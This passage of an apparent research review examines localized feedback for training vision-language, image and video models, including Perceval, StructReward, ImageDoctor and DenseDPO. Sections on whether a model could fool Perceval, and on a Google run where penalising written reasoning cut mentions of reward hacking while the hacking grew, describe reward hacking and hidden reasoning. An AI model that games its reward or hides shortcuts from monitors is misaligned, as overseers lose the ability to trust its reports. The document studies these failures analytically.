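Perceval did better in 14 of the 16 comparisons, with small losses on BLINK for the smaller model and ChartQA for the larger one. Most of the gains are modest. On V*, which has 191 questions, the smaller model answered six more correctly and the larger model four more. Plain GRPO had already raised the smaller model's V* score from 60.73 to 80.10, about six times as much as the mask added.

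Perceval flagged errors only on perception-related training questions, while mathematics questions were trained with plain GRPO. The improvement on MathVision therefore suggests that getting better at reading images also helped with diagrams, as Min and colleagues argue. The scores are consistent with the benchmark's short version, which has 304 problems. If that version was used, the gain is nine problems at each model size.

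It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from locating the errors, because Perceval adds knowledge from a stronger model, which the final-answer reward lacks. A fairer comparison would use the same flags but spread the penalty over the whole response whenever Perceval finds an error. Min and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their results support using Perceval's feedback but don't show that locating the errors matters.

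### Why a heavier penalty did harm

If the flags were always right and covered only the wrong words, a larger $\alpha$ should help, at least up to a point. Min and colleagues tried three values of $\alpha$ with the smaller model.

| Benchmark | $\alpha = 0$ (plain GRPO) | $\alpha = 0.03$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.10 | 81.68 | 83.25 | 78.53 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.17 | 63.09 | 64.92 | 61.78 |
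| MathVision | 23.36 | 22.70 | 26.32 | 22.04 |
| ChartQA | 83.32 | 84.44 | 85.04 | 84.56 |

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the model did worse than plain GRPO on three of the four benchmarks. Min and colleagues attribute this to collateral penalties. In one example, a response places a blue truck "to the left of the white vehicle" when it is on the right. Only "left" is wrong, but flagging the phrase also penalises the other words in it. If the response fails, every word in the phrase gets −1.3, while words outside it get −1. Perceval doesn't write corrections, which would have shown that only one word needed to change.

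The explanation is plausible, though Min and colleagues didn't test it by narrowing the flagged phrases. Wrong flags could cause the same pattern, because a larger $\alpha$ also increases the penalty on true statements that Perceval wrongly flags. The paper doesn't separately report how often Perceval's flags are right.

Chance may also affect these scores. The MathVision score falls, rises and falls again as $\alpha$ grows, and ChartQA at 0.1 is 85.04 here but 86.48 in the main results for what should be the same model. Min and colleagues chose 0.1 because it did best on these benchmarks, so the main results are probably somewhat too high.

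### Could the model learn to fool Perceval?

Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated, without doing the task better. Here, the model could learn to write false claims that Perceval misses. Min and colleagues give two reasons for thinking it didn't. First, Perceval gives no overall score to inflate and only lowers the advantage of particular tokens. Second, the share of responses flagged as containing hallucinations fell early in training and then levelled off. They argue that a continuing fall would have suggested that the model was evading detection.

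The second argument is weak because Perceval itself produced the curve. Leaving false alarms aside, the share of responses it flags is the share that contain a hallucination multiplied by the share of those that it catches. Suppose the flagged share drops from 40% to 20% and stays there. This could happen because hallucinations fell from 50% of responses to 25% while Perceval kept catching 80% of them, or because hallucinations stayed at 50% while its catch rate fell from 80% to 40%. The flagged share can also level off under reward hacking, once the model has found the phrasings that Perceval misses, and a share that kept falling could reflect real improvement. People would have to check a sample of early and late responses to tell these cases apart.

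The benchmark results are better evidence because Perceval doesn't grade them, and they mostly improved. The small penalty is also reassuring because it means training only slightly rewards hiding hallucinations from Perceval. With $\alpha = 0.1$, avoiding detection changes a token's advantage by at most a tenth of its size, and the rest depends on whether the answer is correct. However, the small penalty also means that training still reinforces hallucinations in successful responses.

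### Rewriting from the false phrase

Perceval can also help after training. When it flags a phrase, a program cuts the response just before that phrase and lets the model continue from there. This repeats until Perceval finds no errors or $k$ rounds have passed. In a second version, the program inserts a hint at the cut, with an instruction to reconsider and an explanation of what was wrong, for instance that the mug is not on the brick.

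Min and colleagues compared both versions with majority voting over $k$ answers, using the smaller trained model. A single answer scored 83.25 on V*.

| Method, scores on V* | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 85.34 | 85.86 | 85.86 |
| Cut and continue | 87.96 | 87.96 | 89.53 |
| Cut, add a hint and continue | 86.91 | 87.96 | 88.48 |

Voting stops helping after a few answers, because when a model usually misreads a detail, its wrong readings outnumber its correct ones. Cutting keeps improving results a little. On BLINK, the differences were about one point. The hint did slightly worse than continuing without it, which Min and colleagues attribute to a lack of such self-correction in the model's training data.

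Cutting a response at the flagged phrase and regenerating from there uses the error's location more directly than choosing among finished solutions does. But to show that cutting at the right place matters, we would need a comparison run that restarts the whole response after each flag. The cut discards everything after the phrase, including any true statements, and it saves work only if the text before the phrase is sound.

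Repairing the text doesn't guarantee a better answer, as Uppaal and colleagues found when they had a model rewrite its misread sentences.

### Step matches averaged into one score

Perceval has to process every training response, which takes a lot of compute. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) replace the checking model with a simple program that compares results. For each problem, they take one of VisualPRM's labelled solutions and keep only the steps labelled correct, whose results serve as the reference. The model being trained must number its steps and state a result in each, such as an angle or a length. The program goes through these results in order and looks for an equal number, an equivalent expression or the same short text among the reference results. Each reference result can match only once.

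If $z_i$ is 1 when step $i$ finds a match and 0 otherwise, a response with $M$ steps gets

$$R_{\text{rule}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i, \qquad R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1+0.15\,K)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the format is right, $C$ is 1 if the final answer is right, and $K$ is 1 if the last step's result matches that answer.

Suppose a group has four well-formatted responses. One correct response matches the reference in four of its five steps and gets a reward of 1.04. Another reaches the right answer by luck, matches only in its last step, and gets 0.52. The two wrong responses get 0.10 each, since $C$ cancels any credit for their steps. The advantages are about +1.55, +0.21, −0.88 and −0.88. A final-answer reward would have given advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the lucky response loses most of its reinforcement.

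But the averaging loses the error's location. In the first response, the step that didn't match gets the same +1.55 as the other four, which is more than it would have got if only the final answer were rewarded. StructReward thus helps distinguish good solutions from lucky ones, while Perceval is meant to distinguish good words from bad ones within a solution. The step matches can also rank a group in which every answer is right, but they don't help when every answer is wrong.

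A correct step may fail to match the reference. A valid solution that takes another route might share only its last result with the reference and get the same 0.52 as the lucky one, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. The program also ignores the words around each result, so a step that describes a nonexistent object could still match.

Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 3.6 to 4.4 points for Qwen3-VL models with two, four and eight billion parameters. These gains are relative to the original models, and the full method also includes fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions and extra exercises. No run used final-answer rewards alone, so it is unknown how much the step matches contributed. One of the exercises does use a located error. A strong language model alters a single step of a correct solution, and the model being trained has to detect the error, find it and pick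 the correct version. Removing this exercise lowered the four-billion-parameter model's average from 64.4 to 63.0, but each version was trained only once.

### Preferences at three stages

In *Groc-PO*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) bring feedback to earlier stages without reinforcement learning or a step scorer. They build three preference pairs for each of the 5,733 images in the RLHF-V dataset, one per stage. The first pair's question asks for a list of objects and their attributes. The second pair uses the original RLHF-V question, which usually asks for a description or about how things relate. The third pair's question requires reasoning. The prompt for each later stage includes the preferred answers from the earlier stages.

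For the kitchen photograph, the third prompt would already state that there are three mugs on the table. If the model then says that five guests need one more mug, the error is in the subtraction. The pair separates reasoning from perception, which a preference between two complete answers does not do. However, each stage still has only one label for its whole response.

The loss is DPO with two weights on each pair. The first is 1, 1.25 and 1.5 in the three stages respectively, and the second is larger for pairs that the model can't yet tell apart. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on MMHal-Bench show which parts of the method mattered.

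| Training | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Ordinary DPO, main comparison | 58.3% |
| All three stages without earlier answers in the prompt | 61.0% |
| All three stages with earlier answers, ordinary DPO loss | 60.0% |
| The same with stage weights | 55.0% |
| The same with difficulty weights | 57.0% |
| Full Groc-PO | 47.0% |

Zheng and colleagues compare 61.0% with 47.0% and conclude that the earlier answers are necessary. But the full method also uses the weights. With the ordinary loss, including the earlier answers changed the rate by only one point, or about one response out of 96. Preferences at intermediate stages seem to have had little effect by themselves on this benchmark.

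The weights have the larger effect, and they favour the reasoning stage over the early perception stages that motivated the method. Raising the second and third stages' weights to 1.5 and 2 brought the rate back up to 55.5%. This sensitivity suggests that the 47.0% is partly due to a lucky choice of weights. On AMBER's image descriptions, the gap was much smaller, with a hallucination rate of 25.2% for Groc-PO and 27.3% for DPO.

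### When training changes the text but not the behaviour

Perceval and StructReward both reward or penalise the text a model writes while working towards an answer. That text is useful partly because it can reveal how the model reaches its answer. If training penalises the text, the model may learn to write something else while still reaching its answers in the same way.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while the features of solutions that indicate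 reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the run by those words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It is unclear from the passage whether shortcuts increased in that run too, so the 26% rise may have had another cause. Google sees the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

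Models that reason about images can also give answers that don't depend on their written reasoning. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used spatial questions to test five models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. When they replaced the written reasoning with an empty remark, accuracy fell in 12 of 25 comparisons, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. At least on these questions, the models mostly didn't need the written reasoning, though their confidence in their answers fell without it.

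The team also began the models' reasoning with a false statement. Some models then argued for the wrong option but gave the right answer. The models that best withstood the false statement contradicted their own reasoning most often, even on ordinary questions. In further training runs, accuracy rose while agreement between reasoning and answer declined. Rewarding agreement restored it, but when the team also trained on misleading captions, the model risked falling back on shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues add that agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer.

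Perceval avoids the worst of Google's problem because it penalises false statements about an image, and the model can't change the image. Google's model was penalised for true statements about its own behaviour, and leaving them out made the text less informative. When the text is what the user wants, as with a caption or a radiology report, removing a false claim improves it.

The protection is weaker when the user wants only the answer, because a model could learn to describe the truck's position correctly and still answer from a misreading. It could also stop describing the image, since Perceval can't flag a claim the model doesn't make. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) shows that this can happen even without a penalty. Two earlier methods that train models on their own reasoning, without checking perception, produced explanations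 that contained invented visual details or no visual details.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) uses a test that penalizes omissions. A language model without access to the image reads the description and judges whether it contains enough to work out the answer. A vague description fails, but one with the right number of mugs and an invented vase could pass, because the vase doesn't affect the answer. Perceval would ideally catch the vase, so each check can catch some errors the other misses.

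Perceval's better scores on V* suggest that its training changed more than the wording of responses. In the truck example, the trained model also described more of the scene, finding the white vehicle first and then placing the truck on its right, but this is one hand-picked response. A more direct test would change a single reading in the trained model's reasoning, such as "right" to "left", and measure how often the answer changes. If the answer rarely changed, penalising false phrases would be a poor way to correct the readings that the model uses.

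## Does the argument hold when the output is an image or a video?

A text-to-image model responds to a written prompt with a picture. Suppose a user asks for three mugs on a kitchen table with a grey cat underneath. One picture has all three mugs, but the cat is black and its paw merges into the table leg. Another has a well-drawn grey cat but only two mugs. If an annotator prefers the first picture, the label does not record the wrong colour, the malformed paw or the mug missing from the other picture. In a video, a fault also occurs at a particular time. For example, the cat may look right for three seconds and then grow a fifth leg.

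*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows a pair of images generated from the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has the better layout, but the cat's leg runs into the dog's body. DPO on this pair reinforces the error in the leg along with the layout.

Mixed pairs like this are common. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduces the LPO method, examined Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of over 500,000 human preferences between generated images. It scored the images automatically for beauty and match with the prompt. In over 70% of pairs, the preferred image scored lower on at least one measure. Nearly half of the preferred images scored lower on beauty and about 40% on match, so about 70% would score lower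 on at least one even if the two scores were unrelated. Some of these mismatches must come from errors in the automatic scores, but the overall preference still seems to be a weak guide to either quality.

### Marking regions and words

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset that later work on region-level rewards builds on. It covers about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Three annotators examined each image and put points on anything implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and on anything that contradicted the prompt. Each point represents a disc with a radius of a twentieth of the image's height, so in a square image one point covers about 0.8% of the area. Averaging the annotators' discs gives one heatmap of implausible regions and one of mismatches with the prompt. The annotators also gave the whole image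 four scores and clicked on the prompt words that it failed to match. If the prompt asks for three mugs and the image shows only two, the missing mug has no pixels to mark, but an annotator can click on "three".

The team trained a model to predict this feedback. On images with marked flaws, its heatmaps of implausible regions correlated at 0.56 with the annotators' heatmaps. For mismatches the correlation was only 0.21, and the model found about a third of the mismatched words. The paper suggests that noisy labels are part of the reason, since it is unclear where to mark an absent object.

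The team then used the heatmaps of implausible regions as masks and had Muse, a different image generator, repaint only the masked areas. The system made several repairs of each picture and kept the one with the highest predicted plausibility score. The repaired pictures look better, but the paper supports this only with examples.

The improvement the team measured came from training on plausibility scores alone, without the marked locations. Muse generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the images with the best plausibility scores. Six people then compared the two versions on 100 new prompts. They preferred the fine-tuned version in 52% of comparisons and the original in 17%, so a separate score for plausibility evidently helps.

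### From heatmaps to rewards

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ImageDoctor*, tested the locations directly. They trained a vision-language model on RichHF-18K to predict both scores and heatmaps, then used it as a reward for an image generator. Their baseline was Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to image generation and gives every pixel of an image the same advantage. Their own version adds a term $P_i(h,w)$ from the heatmap to the score $R_i$ of image $i$, and computes a separate advantage at each pixel:

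$$\hat A_i(h,w) = \frac{D_i(h,w) - \text{mean}_j\, D_j(h,w)}{\text{std}_j\, D_j(h,w)}, \qquad D_i(h,w) = R_i + P_i(h,w)$$

Suppose four kitchen pictures score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The highest-scoring picture has a malformed paw, and the heatmap term is −0.4 on the paw and zero everywhere else. That picture's advantage is then −1.34 on the paw and +1.34 elsewhere in the picture. Training therefore discourages the malformed paw and reinforces the rest of the picture, which Perceval's small penalty could not do.

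The same formula also compares the paw with whatever the other three pictures show at those pixels, which raises each of their advantages there by about 0.89. If one of them shows bare floor in that spot, the floor's advantage rises because another picture has a malformed paw there. The same pixels in two separately generated pictures may have nothing in common, unlike the shared opening of two text responses.

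The method still worked better than the image-level reward. Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and evaluated it with three automatic measures. ImageReward and UnifiedReward predict human preference, and CLIPScore measures how well an image matches the prompt.

| Reward used in training | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
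| PickScore, one score per image | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| ImageDoctor, one score per image | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The two ImageDoctor runs share a scorer, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of the heatmaps. On ImageReward, the heatmaps added 0.071, about a third of what ImageDoctor's image-level scores had already added. However, all three measures score the whole picture, so they don't show whether the flagged flaws disappeared. Guo and colleagues offer example pictures as evidence on that point.

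An image generator can be improved somewhat without locating its errors. *STAR* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps one score per image but multiplies the image's advantage by a weight that varies across the picture. The weight is at least 1 and is higher where the generator's own attention links the picture to key words in the prompt. If the prompt is "a bicycle", the bicycle gets more weight than the road. On GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 95% for Flow-GRPO. The largest improvement, from 86% to 94%, was in giving each object the right attributes.

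Like Cat-PO's token weights, these weights measure relevance, not error. If a picture fails because it has two mugs instead of three, training may most strongly discourage the two good mugs. The weights also strengthen the overall training signal relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The comparison with Flow-GRPO doesn't separate the effect of this increase from the effect of where the extra weight goes.

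### Dividing credit among denoising steps

In image generation, a "step" is one round of noise removal. Diffusion and flow models start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, often a few dozen. Every step changes the whole picture, but early steps mostly settle the layout and later ones fill in the details. A score for the finished image therefore has to be divided among steps as well as regions of the image. Flow-GRPO gives every step the same advantage, and Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for these models, applies the preference between finished images to every step.

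Liang, Yuan and colleagues' method, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), makes a new comparison at each step:

1. The generator starts from one partly denoised image and samples several versions of the next step.
2. A preference model trained on noisy images picks the best and the worst version.
3. DPO trains the generator on that pair.
4. A randomly chosen version becomes the starting point for the next step.

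Both images in an SPO pair come from the same noisy image, so they differ only in small details, much like the two texts in a minimal-edit pair. On the SDXL generator, SPO raised an automatic aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36, compared with 6.02 for Diffusion-DPO. But SPO did little to make images follow the prompt better. In the LPO paper's tests, SDXL's GenEval accuracy rose from 49.4% before training to 50.5% with SPO, compared with 57.8% with Diffusion-DPO.

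SPO's design probably explains this. It compares images that already share a layout, so the generator can't learn a better layout from them. It also skips roughly the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, where its preference model is unreliable.

LPO uses a diffusion model as the judge, which can evaluate very noisy images. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LPO on only the noisiest quarter of the steps gave a GenEval accuracy of 48.3%, almost the same as training on all steps (48.4%). Training on only the least noisy quarter gave 40.1%, below the model's 42.6% before LPO training. *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (2024) derives estimates of each step's effect that instead favour the middle steps, so researchers don't agree on which steps deserve the most credit.

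Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, measure each step's contribution. From any partly denoised image, the generator can finish without further randomness, so each intermediate point leads to one definite picture. A reward model scores that picture, and the reward for a step is the change in score:

$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t$$

Here $t$ decreases to zero at the finished image. If the images completed from four successive points score 20, 22, 21 and 23, the three steps between them receive +2, −1 and +2. Scoring each point takes only one completion, compared with 16 for each step in VisualPRM.

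With PickScore as the reward, the generator's score rose from 23.31 with Flow-GRPO to 24.64. Deng and colleagues also adjusted the amount of randomness at each step, but the step rewards beat Flow-GRPO even without that adjustment. But the estimates have to be accurate. When the team finished each picture in a single crude jump, training did worse than with one reward for the final image. The step rewards also scored lower than Flow-GRPO on DeQA, another measure of image quality (4.06 versus 4.22).

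### Labelling a video second by second

In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare five-second clips one second at a time. To make the seconds comparable, the researchers added noise to two copies of a real video and had the generator denoise both. The two clips then had similar motion but different details. In over 60% of pairs, annotators preferred each clip for at least one second.

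The loss keeps these judgements separate:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{f=1}^{F} l_f\,\big[\hat r_f(x^0) - \hat r_f(x^1)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x^0$ and $x^1$ are the two clips, and $\hat r_f$ is the implicit reward of segment $f$. The label $l_f$ is +1 if $x^0$ is better in that segment and −1 if $x^1$ is. If one clip is better for three seconds and worse for two, a label for the whole clip reinforces its faults in those two seconds. With segment labels, those seconds count in favour of the other clip.

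The table gives scores from VisionReward, an automatic judge, on 128 prompts with difficult motion.

| Training | Match with prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Whole-clip labels, independent clips | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| Whole-clip labels, aligned clips | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Majority vote of segment labels, aligned clips | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
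| Segment labels, aligned clips | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

The majority-vote run isolates the value of location better than most experiments on text do, because it uses the same segment judgements as the final run but discards their location. All four of its scores are lower than the final run's. Part of that gap may come from pairs whose segment judgements are tied, which leaves less data to train on.

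Compared with ordinary DPO on independent clips, segment labels were clearly better only on motion. They required 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, but annotation took about as long.

Short segments are also easier to judge. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with human preferences on 70.0% of one-second segments but on only 53.5% of whole clips, which is close to chance. When Wu and colleagues took a majority vote of o3's segment judgements, agreement on whole clips rose to 70.6%. Local judgements can therefore also improve response-level labels.

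### Judging a generated world in chunks

In *WorldReward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for world models that generate video while a user steers the camera. Such a video can look good while ignoring the user's commands, or the reverse, so WorldReward, a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model, gives separate preferences for obedience and visual quality. It compares two videos in chunks of four commands, using the starting image and frames from the start, middle and end of each command. A vote across the chunks then decides each preference.

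On 760 human-labelled pairs, WorldReward matched the human label for obedience 77.6% of the time, compared with 74.2% for GPT-5.5. The experiments don't test the same trained model on whole videos, so they don't show how much judging in chunks contributes. Correcting the training labels raised average agreement from 68.7% to 77.3%, which accounts for much of the performance. Voting also lets a test video win by being slightly better in four of its six chunks, even if it is badly flawed in the other two.

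When WorldReward trains a world model, the feedback does apply to a specific clip. The world model generates one shared beginning and several versions of the next clip, and the reward compares only those versions. On long videos with combined commands, the model followed 19.7% of commands before training and 56.4% afterwards. WorldCompass, an earlier method, reached 54.8%. WorldCompass also trains on single clips, but with separate rewards for camera geometry and frame quality, so the difference between the two methods reflects the judge and not the localisation. Both of WorldReward's preferences were useful, since training on command-following alone gave 52.7% and training on visual quality alone gave 27.8%.

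### Faults without a location

A flawed chain of reasoning has a first error, and a reader can discount whatever follows from it. The regions of a picture have no such order because they form together, and each can influence the others at every denoising step. A malformed paw may result from an awkward pose established much earlier, before any paw was visible. Marking the paw shows where the error appears, but the useful correction may belong to an early step that affected the whole picture.

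Other faults have no specific location. A picture can be badly composed even if every object in it is well drawn, and a heatmap could then mark the whole picture or none of it. The region-level methods allow for this by keeping some image-level feedback. Guo and colleagues keep the overall score and add the heatmap to it, and Shen and colleagues keep some weight on the background because composition and overall quality also affect the reward.

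Lack of motion is a similar fault in video. Annotators often prefer a clean, slow clip to a lively one with visible flaws, and ordinary DPO on independent clips cut the motion score from 0.680 to 0.535. Because no particular second of a slow clip is wrong, labelling each second would probably reward slowness five times instead of once. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the motion by comparing clips with similar movement, even with one label per clip.

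## Why are reliable labels for parts of an output hard to obtain?

One-second pieces of video were easier to judge than whole clips, and the video could be divided simply by time. Text has no such natural units, and a false phrase in a long description is easy to miss. To label phrases or steps, a developer has to pay people to find the errors or rely on a model to find them.

### Cost and agreement

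Human step labels can cost less than is often assumed. VisualProcessBench, a test set released with VisualPRM, has human labels on 26,950 steps of reasoning about images. Wang and colleagues paid 13 people with university degrees about $37 a day each for three days' work. The total was about $1,440, or five cents per step. Assuming eight-hour days, each step took about 42 seconds. At that rate, human labels for the two million steps in VisualPRM's training data would take 2,900 person-days and cost about $107,000, which a large AI company could afford but a university group would struggle to pay.

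Finding errors in long descriptions costs more. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hired an annotation company to correct 1,000 image captions averaging over 200 words. The company charged 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 yuan for one without. The captions contained 1,724 errors, so each located error cost about 9 yuan, or a little over a dollar.

Medical labels require someone who can read the scan. If a radiologist took the same 42 seconds per step and charged $200 an hour, each step would cost about $2.30, and hospitals also need radiologists for patient care. FIRE-MPO avoided this expense by having a second model write the corrections, but the reliability of such labels is limited by that model's accuracy on medical questions.

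Annotators also tend to agree less as the units they label get smaller. In *Models See Hallucinations* (2023), three graduate students labelled errors in video captions. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.741 for paragraphs, 0.647 for sentences and 0.564 for words. On a second set of videos, it fell from 0.783 to 0.688. In RAGTruth, a text-only dataset, the two annotators of each response agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level, according to *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025).

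Response-level labels are not always reliable either. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), annotators of text-only responses reached an agreement of only 0.39 to 0.55 on whether a response contained any hallucination. Yu and colleagues found the same problem with rankings when both responses were flawed. The lower agreement on spans is therefore a weak reason to go back to rankings.

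A developer can also keep the disagreement instead of removing it. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 responses about images in four languages. Three annotators, paid about €15 an hour, examined each response, and the dataset records the share of them who marked each character. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) prompts a model to estimate, for each span it marks, how likely three human annotators would be to agree that the span is hallucinated. Training could then penalise a phrase more heavily if all three annotators marked it than if only one did.

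### Where an error begins and ends

Much of the disagreement over spans is about where they start and end. One question in SHEEP asks what the black sheep in a photograph is doing. The model answers, in French, that the sheep is grazing and that its lowered head shows it is feeding on the surrounding lawn. All three annotators called this an invention, so they would have agreed perfectly on a response-level label. But one marked four short phrases, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer. The three annotators' marks overlap on only 44% of the characters. For pairs of annotators, the characters both marked average 59% of those at least one marked.

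Each choice is defensible, because if there is no black sheep, everything the answer says about it is false. A stricter rule helps, such as the one in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, where annotators marked the smallest span that would have to change to make the response correct. In the kitchen description, this rule would mark only "black", while HalLoc's rule marks both "black" and "cat". A detector that learned one rule would score lower on a test that uses the other, even if it found every error.

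In DetailVerifyBench, annotators corrected each caption with as few changes as possible, and a program compared the two versions to find the boundaries of each error. This makes the boundaries consistent for a given correction, but an error can have several corrections. If a caption places a truck to the left of a white vehicle when it is on the right, an annotator could replace "left" with "right" or swap the two vehicles.

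Step boundaries also cause problems. VisualPRM's program merges steps in solutions with more than 12, so one label can cover several statements. VisualPRM's training solutions average 5.6 steps, compared with 9.4 in VisualProcessBench.

It is also unclear how to label a valid step that follows an error. Suppose a model counts four mugs instead of three and then writes that five minus four is one. The subtraction is correct, but its result is wrong for the photograph. Ong and colleagues discarded everything after the first error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test set for models that use tools, carries an error forward into the labels of later steps, though its experiments include a version that judges each step independently. The task in VisualProcessBench is to find every wrong step. Recent models sometimes correct their own mistakes, and a label that stops at the first error would miss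 the correction.

The right choice depends on how the labels will be used. Restarting a response from its first mistake requires only the position of that mistake. In reinforcement learning, penalising the valid subtraction would discourage correct arithmetic. The choice may not matter much for training a step scorer. When Wang and colleagues trained VisualPRM only on steps up to the first error, its score on VisualProcessBench fell from 62.0 to 61.6.

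Some steps are neither right nor wrong when the model writes them. "Draw a line from A to the midpoint of BC" may be crucial to a proof or useless, and only the later steps show which. A human annotator can read ahead, but VisualPRM is given only the steps so far. The annotators of VisualProcessBench could also label a step neutral if it contained no reasoning or added no information. They gave this label to 2,674 steps, about 10%, which the benchmark leaves out of its scores.

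### What the text leaves out

If a radiology report omits a nodule, an annotator has no words to mark. SHEEP excludes such omissions by definition, since Mickus and colleagues ask only whether what the model wrote is true. A model trained only on marked spans can lower its penalty by writing less, which may be part of why coverage fell in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

In a chain of reasoning, an annotator can attach an omission to a step. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues classified the wrong steps in VisualProcessBench, and one of their categories was incompleteness, for steps that lack a key detail. But when a description never mentions a cat that is in the image, there is no such step to label.

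Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EmoGavel*, turn omissions into a training target. Their model watches a video clip, reads two descriptions of a person's emotional state and chooses the better one. The better description is one that people preferred, and the other is often a damaged copy of it. Three kinds of damage replace words, for example "disappointed" with "confident". The fourth removes evidence, such as the phrase "with a restrained tone". Because a program keeps the removed phrase $m$, the model can learn to supply it. In reinforcement learning, the model's guess $\hat m$ earns

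$$R_{\text{miss}} = \text{F1}(\hat m, m) + \max\big(0, \cos(\hat m, m)\big)$$

F1 is high only if the guess includes most of the removed words and few others. The cosine measures similarity of meaning, so a paraphrase also gets some credit. The model receives this reward, scaled by 0.25, only if it also chose the right description.

The table shows scores out of 100 on the pairs where the damage was an omission.

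| Training | Choosing the complete description | Naming the missing content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 18.7 |
| Human preferences | 80.5 | 26.8 |
| Preferences, including damaged copies | 78.5 | 29.6 |
| The same with removed content as a target | 92.5 | 63.9 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 62.5 |

Models trained only on preferences learned to choose the complete description much better than to say what the other one lacked. Supplying the removed content as a training target more than doubled the score for saying what was missing. Reinforcement learning brought no further improvement on omissions, but it raised the score for locating a reversed emotion from 78.4 to 92.4.

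However, the missing phrase is still present in the other description, so the model could find it by comparing the two texts, without watching the clip. A radiologist who checks a single report has no complete version to compare it with, and writing one is most of the work. Any description also omits almost everything in the image, so someone has to decide what it should contain. A more general method would be to check each description against a list of visual facts, like those in *Grounding the Score*.

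Response-level labels have an advantage here. A judge who compares two reports can prefer the one that mentions the nodule without marking any words.

### Judges that miss wrong steps

A model can replace the human annotator if it can detect the errors. VisualProcessBench tests this ability on 2,866 problems from five benchmarks, most of them mathematical, with solutions by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models. Excluding neutral steps, the solutions contain 16,585 correct steps and 7,691 wrong ones. The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50.

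In early 2025, many open models scored close to that. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.0 and InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0, while the best general-purpose model in the test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 62.3. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on wrong ones. If both scores cover all the steps together, the model flagged about 3,140 steps as wrong, but only about 1,040 of them were, which is 14% of all the wrong steps. Only a third of its flags were right, and random flags would have been right almost as often, because 32% of the steps are wrong. Wang and colleagues found that such models label most steps as correct.

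Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report scores from October 2026 in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. They compare their scorer, BayesianPRM, with a standard scorer and two other recent ones. All four are built on the eight-billion-parameter InternVL3 and trained on an updated version of VisualPRM's data. BayesianPRM had the best overall score, 62.23, against 59.79 for the standard scorer. The researchers describe the overall score as pooled over all steps, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures. The scores for the five source benchmarks are averages of the two F1 scores, as in 2025.

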